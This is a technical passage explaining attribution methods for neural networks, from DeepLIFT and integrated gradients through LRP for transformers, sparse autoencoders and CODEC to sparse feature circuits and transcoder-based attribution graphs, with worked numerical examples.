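DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje published in 2017, is a propagation method like LRP. It runs the network on the input and a reference input, records how much each node changed, and distributes these changes instead of the values. In its simplest form, the share of input i is its weighted change wᵢΔUᵢ divided by the total change Δz. A bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out and gets no share.

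With 0 as the reference for F, moving x from 0 to 2 changes 1 − x from 1 to −1, so the ReLU node's output falls from 1 to 0. The node's average slope over that range is ½. Following the change through to the output gives x a contribution of 1, which is correct.

Integrated gradients, from a 2017 paper by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, does not need rules for individual nodes. It moves in a straight line from the reference x̃ to the input x and averages the gradient along the way:

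contribution of i = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ between x̃ and x

The contributions sum to f(x) − f(x̃). For F, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is ½, and multiplying that by 2 gives 1. For the product x₁ × x₂, which had no additive answer, each factor receives 3, half of the score of 6, when the input is (2, 3) and the reference is (0, 0).

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients can disagree when the network has several layers. Consider Y = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 2) − ReLU(x₂)), with input (4, 1) and reference (0, 0). The inner nodes change from 0 to 2 and from 0 to 1, and Y changes from 0 to 1. DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ contributions of 2 and −1. Along the straight path from reference to input, Y stays at zero for the first two thirds, so the average gradient is only (⅓, −⅓), and integrated gradients gives contributions of 1.33 and −0.33. Both pairs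 sum to 1. They differ because DeepLIFT uses the average slope of each node separately, whereas integrated gradients averages the gradient of the whole network along the path.

A computer has to approximate the average with a limited number of steps. Samek and colleagues used five steps from each of five random starting points near zero, or 25 evaluations per image. At that setting they could produce 5.8 explanations per second on VGG-16, far fewer than with LRP. Someone also has to choose the reference, and if it is a black image, both methods again assign no contribution to black pixels.

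### What normalisation and attention break

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represent each token as a vector of numbers. Researchers first applied LRP to only parts of these networks. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used it to score attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, but did not trace relevance back to the input words. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations also skipped the blocks between the attention layers.

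Normalisation layers are one obstacle. They divide each number in a vector by a measure of the size of the whole vector. For the vector (3, 4), one common version divides by √((9 + 16)/2), or 3.54, so the first output is 0.85. For this output, gradient times input assigns a contribution of +0.54 to the first number and −0.54 to the second. These sum to zero because doubling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. A rule based on the gradient would therefore lose almost all of the contribution at every normalisation layer.

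The usual remedy is to treat the normalisation divisor as a constant. The first output then depends only on the first input, which receives all of its relevance. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derive this rule from a linear approximation around zero. Bach and colleagues had in effect done the same in 2015 by ignoring normalisation layers in the backward pass. The rule preserves contributions through the layer, but the explanation cannot show that a large value elsewhere in the vector reduced an output.

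Attention is harder for propagation rules because it multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. For each token, an attention head compares a query vector with the key vectors of all the tokens to get one match score per token. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. The output is the weighted sum of the tokens' value vectors, which also depend on the input.

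### One attention step worked through

Suppose two tokens have the single numbers 4 and 8 as their values. Their match scores are 1.10 (the natural logarithm of 3) and 0, so softmax gives them weights of ¾ and ¼. The output is ¾ × 4 + ¼ × 8 = 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose the output's contribution to the network's score is also 5.

| | Basic rule applied to both factors | Attention weights held constant | AttnLRP |
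|---|---|---|---|
| Value of token 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Value of token 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Weight of token 1 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Weight of token 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Applying the basic rule to the values and then again to the weights counts every product twice. Ali and colleagues avoided this in 2022 by holding the attention weights constant, which makes the step linear. The explanation then shows what information the head moved, but not which words made it attend to one token over another. Achtibat and colleagues split each product equally between its two factors. They derive this split from Shapley values with a baseline of zero, and it matches the 3 and 3 that integrated gradients gave for 2 × 3.

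AttnLRP next has to take the weights' 2.5 back through softmax. Its rule is

C(match score i) = match score i × (C(weight i) − weight i × total)

where the total is the 2.5. Token 1 receives 1.10 × (1.5 − ¾ × 2.5) = −0.41. The sign makes sense, since a higher match score for token 1 would move attention from the value 8 to the value 4 and lower the output. Token 2 receives 0 because its match score is 0. From here the rule for products divides the −0.41 equally between the query and the key of token 1.

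The rest, 2.91 of the original 5, goes to a constant term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that this is justified because softmax gives nonzero weights even when all match scores are zero, so part of its output is constant. But the tokens' contributions no longer have to add up to the score.

The division between tokens is also partly arbitrary. Adding 1 to both match scores changes neither the weights nor the output, but the rule now gives −0.79 to token 1 and +0.38 to token 2, still a total of −0.41. This is the problem of reference values again, since the rule measures match scores from zero although only their differences affect the output.

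Earlier attempts to enforce conservation at softmax were numerically unstable. One approach passed each weight's contribution straight to its match score. In the example, token 2's match score of 0 would then receive a contribution of 1, and the next step would divide by zero. Another approach spread the constant term evenly. Achtibat and colleagues tested the two approaches on a question about a Wikipedia passage on Mount Everest. Both produced contributions as large as 10¹⁵, and the resulting pictures looked like random noise. With AttnLRP or constant attention weights, the contributions stayed between −4 and 4.

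For the linear layers of language models, Achtibat and colleagues use the epsilon rule, with which they saw no noise. Explanations of image transformers are noisy, so for these they use the gamma rule outside the attention layers, and γ has to be tuned to the model and the data. They suggest skipping the softmax rule in standard image models when speed matters, because it adds little.

### Relevance patching and the newest versions

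Researchers who study language models often want to measure how much an internal component, rather than an input word, contributes to the output. The standard technique is activation patching, which runs the model on one prompt, replaces one component's activation with its value from a second prompt, and records how the output changes. Each component needs a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's change in activation by the gradient. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass in total.

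Relevance patching (*RelP*; Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps this procedure but replaces the gradient with the factor c from LRP. In the main test, the first prompt describes one person giving an object to another, and the second swaps the two names. A component's contribution is thus relative to the second prompt, much as a DeepLIFT contribution is relative to a reference input. Conservation does not carry over, because the LRP factors preserve total relevance when they multiply activations, but not necessarily when they multiply differences between activations.

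Relevance patching holds attention weights and normalisation divisors constant. Many transformers also contain gates, which multiply two numbers computed from the same input. Gradient times input counts such a product twice, assigning 6 to each factor of 2 × 3. The half rule halves both amounts, so each factor receives 3. Activation functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, pass their contributions straight through, as in LRP. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, these changes raised the correlation with activation patching from 0.006 to 0.956.

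All of these rules change only the backward pass, so the model's output stays the same. A programmer can implement them by treating certain quantities as constants, computing an ordinary gradient, and multiplying it by the activations. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes LRP this way for forecasting models. It ranks the inputs by their absolute contributions, averaged over many examples, so the result describes the model's general behaviour rather than a single prediction.

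*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also uses relevance patching with the half rule for gates, but in the opposite direction. It computes the backward pass on the corrupted prompt and estimates the effect of restoring each component's original activation. The attention weights that the rules hold constant therefore come from the corrupted prompt. The model may attend to different words there, so a component can receive a different contribution in each direction for the same pair of prompts.

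*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) aims to avoid writing new rules for every architecture. Its program, DynamicLRP, works on the graph of elementary operations that deep-learning software already builds to compute gradients. It starts at the output and normally visits an operation once all the contributions from later operations have arrived. Some branches instead carry a placeholder called a "promise". Operations on such a branch store their forward computation and their rule for dividing contributions, and the program applies these later. A new model needs no rules of its own if the program already covers all its operations.

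## Explaining a prediction through one sparse code

The alternative to passing the score down to pixels or words is to explain it through the atoms of a sparse code. To find the sparse code z of a piece of data x with a dictionary Φ, one looks for the z that minimises

‖x − Φz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, multiplied by a constant λ. Every atom in use adds to the total being minimised, so a larger λ gives a code with fewer atoms. Penalising the sum of absolute values sets most coefficients to exactly zero and keeps the problem tractable. Counting the nonzero coefficients would be more natural, but nobody knows a fast way to find the best code under that rule. Statisticians call this minimisation with absolute values the lasso. To learn the dictionary as well, a program alternates between finding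 codes for the current atoms and improving the atoms for the current codes.

### Classifying the code

If a linear classifier takes z as input, the score is Y = w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ + b, and the contribution of atom i is exactly wᵢzᵢ.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2009), in *Linear Spatial Pyramid Matching Using Sparse Coding for Image Classification*, built a classifier of this kind. They summarised the edges in each patch of 16 × 16 pixels with a SIFT descriptor, a list of 128 numbers, and computed a sparse code for each descriptor with 1,024 atoms. For each of 21 overlapping regions (the whole image, its quarters and its sixteenths), they kept each atom's largest absolute coefficient. A linear support vector machine classified the resulting 21,504 numbers. Each number comes from one atom's coefficient for one patch, so we can trace its contribution to a place in the image, as in HMAX.

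The additive classifier was also more accurate. Yang and colleagues tested it on Caltech-101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, and measured an accuracy of 73.2 percent with 30 training images per class. A nonlinear classifier on histograms, which assign each descriptor to a single standard pattern, reached 64.0 percent, and a linear classifier on histograms reached 58.8 percent.

A kernel classifier's score generally can't be split into one contribution per atom. The score is Σₛ αₛ κ(z, zˢ) + b, where the kernel κ measures how similar z is to the code zˢ of a training example. For example, if κ is the squared dot product, z = (1, 2) and zˢ = (1, 1), the kernel value is (1 + 2)² = 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The 1 comes from the first atom alone and the first 4 from the second alone, but the last 4 depends on both.

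Some kernels avoid this problem. The histogram intersection kernel takes the smaller of each pair of matching entries and adds up the results, so its score is a sum over entries. Landecker used a generalisation of it in his own sparse coding experiments. This kernel places the points from two images in a grid and counts how many they have in common in each cell. A point's cell depends on all its coordinates, so the score splits into contributions from cells but not from atoms.

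### Atoms that compete

When atoms overlap, as they usually do, the method for computing the code affects the explanation. The table shows an example with atoms (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), input x = (1, 0) and λ = 0.2. It compares the code that minimises the lasso objective with the code from a one-step encoder, ReLU(Φᵀx − 0.1), which takes the dot product of x with each atom, subtracts 0.1 and replaces negative results with zero. The classifier's score is z₁ − z₂.

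| | Optimised code | One-step code |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | (0.9, 0) | (0.9, 0.5) |
| Rebuilt input | (0.9, 0) | (1.2, 0.4) |
| Squared reconstruction error | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Contributions | 0.9 and 0 | 0.9 and −0.5 |

The second atom points partly in the same direction as x, so its dot product with x is 0.6, and the one-step encoder gives it a coefficient of 0.5. In the optimised code, the first atom accounts for most of x and leaves only (0.1, 0). The dot product of the second atom with this remainder is 0.06, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the second atom's coefficient stays at zero. A reader of the one-step explanation would conclude that the input contained evidence against the class, but the optimised explanation contains no such evidence.

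Statisticians call this effect explaining away. If the grass is wet, learning that it rained makes it less likely that the sprinkler was on. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes a limitation of encoders that make only one pass. It also presents an encoder that repeats its calculation several times, so that evidence already explained by some atoms can count less toward others.

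### Better reconstruction and worse classification

Many researchers assumed that sparse codes help classifiers because they rebuild the data well from few atoms. If so, a code that is sparser and rebuilds the data better should give a lower classification error. Landecker tested this with SIFT descriptors and a dictionary of 1,024 atoms from Yang and colleagues. He used two algorithms that let the user set the number of atoms per descriptor. Least angle regression (LARS) adds one atom at a time and, in the form he describes, never drops one. Subspace Pursuit can replace atoms it chose earlier.

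His first images showed a car or a plane on an unrelated background, with seven levels of variation in the object's position, size and rotation. Reconstruction error fell steadily as he allowed more atoms, and the curve looked almost the same at every level of variation. Classification error was usually lowest at a moderate number of atoms. It rose with the variation until, at the highest level, the classifier was close to guessing. Each test used only 30 images per class, and the error bars were large.

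The pattern was clearer on three larger sets of photographs. The table gives the setting at which each algorithm classified best. The reconstruction error is the length of x − Φz divided by the length of x.

| Data set | Algorithm | Atoms per descriptor | Reconstruction error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | Subspace Pursuit | 2 | 0.45 | 27.2% |
| Caltech-101 | LARS | 8 | 0.50 | 26.5% |
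| Graz-02 (bikes, cars, people) | Subspace Pursuit | 4 | 0.38 | 16.1% |
| Graz-02 (bikes, cars, people) | LARS | 8 | 0.55 | 15.2% |
| 15 kinds of scene | Subspace Pursuit | 4 | 0.30 | 24.4% |
| 15 kinds of scene | LARS | 16 | 0.37 | 22.1% |

On every data set, Subspace Pursuit used fewer atoms and rebuilt the descriptors better, yet LARS classified better. LARS can rebuild a descriptor worse with eight atoms than Subspace Pursuit does with two because it raises its coefficients gradually, so they are still too small when it stops. On the first two data sets, the difference in classification error is less than one percentage point, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The evidence that LARS classifies better comes mostly from the scenes, where the difference is 2.3 points and the standard deviations are 0.7 and 0.5.

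Low reconstruction error is a poor guide to whether the atoms capture what matters for the label. When the classifier is linear and uses only z, the contributions wᵢzᵢ are exact even if the code rebuilds x badly. But a large reconstruction error makes the atoms harder to interpret. If the rebuilt patch looks nothing like the original, pictures of the atoms don't show what was in the patch.

Classification accuracy is not enough to choose between codes. Landecker cites experiments by Coates and Ng in which encodings that need much less computation than sparse coding, including Φᵀx with small values set to zero, often classified about as well. These encodings have no competition between atoms, so two classifiers with similar accuracy could give different explanations of the same image.

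### Sparse codes of a network's activations

Most networks do not take a sparse code as their input. To explain a network that already exists, researchers compute sparse codes of the activations in one of its layers, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network with two parts. Given the activation vector a, the encoder computes the code and the decoder rebuilds the activations from it:

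z = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)
â = z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ + b

The vectors d₁ to dₙ are the atoms, and b and c are constant vectors. Training adjusts W, the atoms and the constants to make â close to a while keeping z sparse. *Automatic Image-Level Morphological Trait Annotation for Organismal Images* (2026) applies this version to a vision transformer to find traits of organisms in photographs. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so the user directly chooses the number of active atoms.

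The encoder works in one step, like the second method in the table on competing atoms. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as amortised sparse coding. The lengthy computation happens once, during training, and the encoder then produces a code for each new activation almost immediately, though that code may not be optimal.

Training can remove the mistake in the two-atom example, because the encoder's weights don't have to equal the atoms. If the second atom has the encoder weights (0, 1.25), its coefficient is 0 when the input is (1, 0) and 1 when the input is the atom itself. But dictionaries normally have more atoms than the activations have dimensions. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a one-step encoder cannot then recover all sparse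 codes, even under conditions in which a better algorithm could.

Three atoms in a plane, pointing 120 degrees apart, show why. Every point in the plane is a combination of at most two of them with positive coefficients. When atom 1 is present with either atom 2 or atom 3, its coefficient must not depend on the amount of the other atom, so its encoder weights must be perpendicular to both atoms 2 and 3. In a plane, only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, and with zero weights the encoder could not detect atom 1.

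One remedy is to keep the trained dictionary but find the code for each input by optimisation, which takes more computation per explanation. O'Neill and colleagues also tried encoders with extra layers and found that these could yield more interpretable features than the usual encoder on activations from the language model GPT-2.

### The part of the score outside the atoms

The rest of the network uses a rather than â, so an explanation has to include the reconstruction error e = a − â. Suppose the next step is a linear read-out, Y = w · a, where we leave out any constant. Substituting a = z₁d₁ + … + zₙdₙ + b + e gives

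Y = Σ zᵢ(w · dᵢ) + w · b + w · e

One unit of atom i adds w · dᵢ to the score. This amount is the same for every input, and multiplying it by the coefficient zᵢ gives the atom's contribution. The term w · b does not depend on the input either. *Beyond Interpretability* initializes b to the average activation. If b stays near that value during training, w · b is roughly the score of an average activation, and the atoms' contributions explain how this input's score differs from it.

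The last term, w · e, can be large even when e is small. Take the activation a = (6, 8, 1) and the read-out weights w = (0.5, −0.5, 5), which give a score of 3 − 4 + 5 = 4. Suppose the autoencoder has atoms (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), constant b = (1, 0, 0), and code (5, 8). The autoencoder then rebuilds the activation as (6, 8, 0), so e = (0, 0, 1).

| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
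| Atom 1 | 5 × 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Atom 2 | 8 × (−0.5) | −4 |
| Constant b | 1 × 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reconstruction error | 1 × 5 | 5 |
| Score | | 4 |

The error e makes up only 1 percent of the squared length of a, which most people would consider an excellent reconstruction. Yet the contributions of the atoms and the constant sum to −1, which would give the opposite label. This can happen because training penalizes errors equally in all directions, while the read-out weights some directions far more than others. An explanation that lists atoms should therefore also report w · e.

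The parts sum to the score for any code, however poor, because e contains whatever the code misses. In the earlier example, the input is (1, 0) and the atoms are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). If the read-out weights are (1, 1), the score is 1. With the optimised code, the atoms contribute 0.9 and 0, and the error contributes 0.1. With the one-step code, the atoms contribute 0.9 and 0.7, and the error contributes −0.6. Both sets sum to 1, so the sum cannot show which code is better. A large error term of either sign is a warning, but even a small one can result from errors that cancel. Researchers have worked out when a sparse code is unique, but a trained encoder may still not find it.

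### Nonlinear layers above the code

If more layers lie between the code and the score, w is no longer constant. The usual approximation replaces w with the gradient of the score with respect to the activations, ∇Y, so the contribution of atom i is about zᵢ(∇Y · dᵢ). This is gradient times input with the atoms as inputs, and it has the same weaknesses as that method.

For example, let Y = ReLU(s − 3), where s is a weighted sum of the activations and two atoms contribute 4 and 2 to s. Then s = 6, Y = 3 and the gradient of Y with respect to s is 1. The approximation assigns the atoms contributions of 4 and 2, which sum to twice the score. Removing the first atom would reduce s to 2 and Y to 0, so the score would fall by 3, not 4.

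Integrated gradients does better here. As both coefficients grow together from zero to their actual values, Y stays constant for the first half of the path, so the average gradient is ½ and the atoms receive 2 and 1. In a real network, one would also have to include e as an input. Running the upper layers on â instead would explain a score that the network never computed. One can also train sparse autoencoders at several layers and trace contributions from one code to the next.

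### Naming atoms and finding them in the image

A list of contributions such as "atom 417: +2.5" is of little use until someone works out what atom 417 represents. An atom in a deep layer is a direction in the activations rather than a pattern of pixels, so researchers have to infer its meaning from the inputs on which its coefficient is large.

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) shows several ways of doing this. Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on a ResNet-18 image classifier with ten classes, placing it after the final average pooling, just below the linear read-out, where the formula with w · dᵢ holds exactly. The autoencoder's coefficients can be negative. To find the atoms that matter for a class, he averaged each atom's coefficient over all images of that class. He then looked at the images with the largest coefficients and generated artificial images to maximize a coefficient. For one atom,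 the artificial image changed from noise into circles and then into golf balls.

One atom had large coefficients on images of churches and of tall, column-shaped petrol pumps, so Flovik called it the "tower" feature. When he weakened its influence on the read-out, accuracy fell on petrol pumps, hardly changed on churches, and rose slightly on chain saws. The name describes what the atom responds to, but its effect on the score depends on the class, because each class has its own w in the formula. The same coefficient can therefore contribute positively to one class and negatively to another.

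Flovik uses Grad-FAM to locate an atom in a particular image. It adapts Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence a class, to the coefficient of a single atom. The map can be very precise in his network. If the encoder is linear, it and the average pooling only multiply and add, so the coefficient is a sum of terms from the positions in the last convolutional layer, plus a constant. But each position already combines information from a large area of the photograph, and the highlighted region can be wider or narrower than the part that mattered.

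In Flovik's main example, the network classified a photograph of a church and a golf ball as "church". Grad-CAM highlighted the church tower. Grad-FAM gave a separate map for each active atom. The strongest atom's map covered the church, the second the golf ball and the third the tower. The network had therefore detected the golf ball, although the Grad-CAM map did not show it. Either suppressing the church atom or strengthening the golf ball atom changed the label to "golf ball".

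These changes support the names Flovik gave the two atoms, although his method does not remove an atom cleanly. It rescales the read-out's weights, most strongly in the coordinates where the atom has large entries, so it also changes the contribution of any other atom that uses those coordinates.

A name is weaker evidence without an intervention of this kind. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of an aircraft classifier, warns that an atom's top images can form a coherent group even if the atom has no influence on the output. The top images also show only what the atom responds to when its coefficient is largest. In the image being explained, the coefficient may be moderate, and the atom might respond to something else at that level.

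Labelling thousands of atoms by looking through their top images by hand is impractical, and researchers have begun to automate the task. *Explaining Representations In Deep Neural Networks* (Bykov, 2026) presents a method that assigns text labels to units in vision networks, and a framework that breaks a network's decisions down into sparse combinations of concepts.

### Coding the contributions instead of the activations

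An autoencoder trained on activations uses its atoms to represent whatever varies most in the layer, whether or not it affects the output. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) introduces CODEC, which instead computes how much each hidden unit contributed to the output and then finds a sparse code for those contributions.

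In the three-number example above, the activation was (6, 8, 1), and the autoencoder missed the last number because it was small. The contributions of these numbers are 3, −4 and 5, so the last one is now the largest. An autoencoder that missed it would have a large reconstruction error and would learn to include it.

Melander and colleagues applied CODEC to ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies images into 1,000 categories, using the 50,000 validation images of the ImageNet data set. For each image, they used integrated gradients with ten steps to measure how much each unit in a layer contributed to the highest class score. They added up the contributions within each channel, the set of units that detect the same pattern at different positions, to get one number per channel for each image. For each layer, they trained an autoencoder on these numbers, with three times as many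 atoms as channels and no negative entries in the atoms.

Melander and colleagues call the atoms "modes". Each mode is a group of channels that tend to raise the winning score together. On average across the layers, the autoencoders accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the contributions (R² = 0.85). Autoencoders trained on activations reached an R² of 0.84, but an error in reproducing activations may or may not affect the score, whereas an error in reproducing contributions misstates how much the channels contributed to it.

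To test the modes, Melander and colleagues picked the mode whose coefficients correlated best with a class and removed the channels with the largest weights in it. For the class "black widow", they took channels from the two best modes. Removing 2 percent of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widows and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels, the network could recognise black widows and little else. Across many classes, disabling the target class took fewer channels when they were chosen from contribution modes than from activation modes. Both kinds of autoencoder fitted their data about equally well, so a better fit is unlikely to explain the difference.

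This is good evidence that the modes identify channels a class depends on. It is weaker evidence about single predictions, because the researchers chose the modes by their correlation with a class over the whole data set and then measured accuracy on that class. They did not test whether the few modes active for one photograph account for that photograph's score.

CODEC produces a contribution map for an individual image by following the gradient from the score back to the pixels, only along routes through a mode's main channels, and multiplying the result by the pixel values. The maps for two modes that correlated with the class "violin" highlighted features such as shiny wood and hands, including in images of other classes. The maps use gradient times input because integrated gradients would take much longer. They therefore only approximate the contributions from which Melander and colleagues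 derived the modes.

CODEC's explanations also leave out evidence against the winning class, because Melander and colleagues kept only the positive contributions when they analyzed modes. In the three-number example, this would leave 3 and 5, which sum to 8 although the score is 4. Someone who wants to know why an image nearly received a different label would also need the −4. Because the code describes the output of integrated gradients, any mistake in that first step carries over to the modes.

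The results were weaker on ViT-B, a vision transformer. Melander and colleagues treated its tokens as positions and its hidden dimensions as channels, and they suggest this may not match how transformers organise information. Removing channels still affected the target class more when the channels came from contribution modes rather than activation modes. Activation modes correlated better with the classes, but in the deeper half of the network, removing their main channels from the token vectors hurt unrelated classes more than the target class. Some of the channels most active for a class may therefore lower its score, which an autoencoder trained on activations alone cannot detect.

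## Tracing a prediction through sparse codes at several layers

A list of atoms from one layer doesn't explain why those atoms were active. For example, if an atom for golf balls raised a score, the list doesn't show which simpler patterns activated it. One way to find out is to compute sparse codes at several layers and link their atoms into a graph. Each node is an atom that is active on the given input, and each edge represents the contribution of one atom to a later atom or to the output.

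Researchers have built these graphs mainly for language models. A language model is also a classifier, because it takes a text and computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Each token has a vector called the residual stream. Attention layers add information from other tokens to this vector. Feed-forward blocks, small networks between the attention layers, process each token's vector separately and add the result to it.

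### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia-70M, a small six-layer language model. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer and feed-forward block, and on the residual stream after every layer. Each dictionary had 64 times as many atoms as the activations had dimensions. As in the one-layer decomposition, they kept the reconstruction errors so that the model's output stayed the same, and they treated each error as a separate node. The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance in the activations.

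The method then estimates how much each node affects the output. It uses pairs of inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score that compares two possible next words, log P(are) − log P(is). A node's effect is the change in this score when activation patching replaces the node's value on the first input with its value on the second.

Attribution patching, the faster gradient-based method, worked well for most nodes, but its estimates were too small in the earliest layers. Marks and colleagues therefore used the gradient at ten points between the node's two values, as in integrated gradients.

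The method keeps every node whose estimated effect, positive or negative, exceeds a threshold, then estimates the edges between these nodes in a similar way. Suppose an earlier atom's coefficient rises by 2, each unit of that rise adds 0.5 to a later atom's coefficient, and each unit of the later coefficient adds 3 to the score. The edge between the two atoms is then 2 × 0.5 × 3 = 3. Some of an atom's influence on the next layer's residual stream passes through the attention and feed-forward nodes in between, and the method subtracts that part to avoid counting it twice.

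Marks and colleagues average the effects over many examples, so their circuits describe how the model handles a type of sentence. An atom that raises the score in some sentences and lowers it in others can be left out of the circuit because its effects cancel in the average. The same steps work on a single input without a paired input, using zero as each atom's second value. The simple gradient estimate then matches the one for a single sparse code, except for its sign.

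### Keeping the circuit and removing it

Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on four types of sentence in which the verb has to agree with the subject. In one type, the model reads "The athlete that the managers like" and has to prefer "does" to "do". They kept the nodes in the circuit, set all the others to their average values, and calculated

(score with the circuit − score with all nodes averaged) / (score of the full model − score with all nodes averaged)

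If the full model scores 4, the circuit scores 3 and the averaged model scores 0, the ratio is 0.75. They call this ratio faithfulness, although it measures only whether the circuit reproduces the output. They applied the test from layer 2 upwards, because nodes in the earliest layers respond to particular words, which may not occur in new sentences.

Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. This comparison is biased towards the sparse codes, because a single error node contains everything the atoms missed in a whole activation vector. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream, so part of the circuits' success came from nodes that nobody can interpret. Removing the error nodes from the attention layers and feed-forward blocks did less damage.

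The reverse experiment removed nodes in the circuit and kept the rest of the model. Removing only a few nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the error nodes in place, whereas it took hundreds of neurons to do the same. This is good evidence that the model needs those few nodes, but not that the circuit is complete, because removing any one node from a chain can stop information from passing through it.

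A circuit has to be small for a person to label all its nodes, so for the sentences about athletes and managers, Marks and colleagues chose a high threshold that left 86 nodes. Some atoms in this circuit detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb. Others detect the start or end of the clause about the managers and help carry the subject's number past it. This account is plausible, but the circuit's ratio was only 0.21, so most of the model's performance remains unexplained.

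### Transcoders and linear edges

An edge in these circuits may pass through a feed-forward block, which is nonlinear, so the gradient only approximates the edge's effect. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoid this approximation by replacing the blocks with transcoders, extending a method they credit to Dunefsky and colleagues. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs its own input, a transcoder predicts a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its atoms take over the block's computation.

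Ameisen and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders, in which an atom reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer's block and all later blocks. This shortens the graphs. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen atoms, which the cross-layer version reduced to atoms in layer 1. But the longer graph also showed Copenhagen and Denmark atoms reinforcing each other. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph leaves out part of its mechanism.

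Attention weights and normalisation are still nonlinear. Ameisen and colleagues record the attention weights and normalisation divisors for the prompt and treat them as constants, as relevance patching does. An atom's influence on a later atom then passes only through fixed multiplications and additions:

edge from s to t = coefficient of s × fixed weight from s to t

The edges arriving at an atom from earlier nodes add up to its total input, so each edge is an exact contribution to that total. If the total is above a threshold, it becomes the atom's coefficient. Otherwise the coefficient is zero. The table shows invented numbers for a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas.

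| Atom | Contributions it receives | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Say "Austin" | Texas 6, say a capital 2, reconstruction error −1 | 7 |
| Texas | Dallas 3.5, state 1, reconstruction error −0.5 | 4 |

The Texas atom has a coefficient of 4 and a weight of 1.5 to the "Austin" atom, so the edge between them is 6. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing a contribution back stops at them.

### A model corrected for one input

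Transcoders alone are a poor substitute for the original blocks. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the feed-forward blocks in an 18-layer research model with a transcoder of 10 million atoms, the most likely next token stayed the same on half of the test prompts. To exclude easy prompts, they tested only those on which the original model was correct but less than 80 percent confident.

To explain a prediction on a particular prompt, researchers add the reconstruction errors back to the replacement model as constants and fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors. The corrected replacement then has exactly the same activations and output as the original model on that prompt, but this match is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. Suppose the original computes x² and the replacement computes 2x. At x = 3 they give 9 and 6, so the correction is 3. The corrected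 replacement, 2x + 3, matches the original at x = 3, but at x = 4 it gives 11 instead of 16.

An attribution graph describes the corrected replacement. Its edges are exact for that model, but for the original model they are hypotheses.

### Pruning the graph

A short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. They divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same node. They multiply these fractions along each path to the output and add up the products. In the table, Texas supplies 6/9 of the influence on "Austin", and Dallas supplies 3.5/5 of the influence on Texas, so the path from Dallas through Texas has a strength of 0.67 × 0.7 = 0.47.

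With the default settings, pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80 percent of the influence. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and leaves about one edge in 500. This is a reasonable way to decide what to display, but influence is computed from absolute values, so it does not distinguish support from opposition. An atom that raises the output through one path and lowers it equally through another can rank high even though its total effect is zero.

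The same calculation gives the share of the output that traces back to the prompt. If the table's Dallas, state and "say a capital" atoms depend only on the prompt's tokens, 82 percent of the influence on "Austin" comes from tokens and 18 percent from error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues call the tokens' share the replacement score. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the replacement score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. A more lenient measure, which gives credit for partial explanations, was 0.80 and 0.78 respectively.

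### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model from Anthropic, using a transcoder with 30 million atoms. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues wanted to know whether the model first identified the state or had memorised an association between the two cities.

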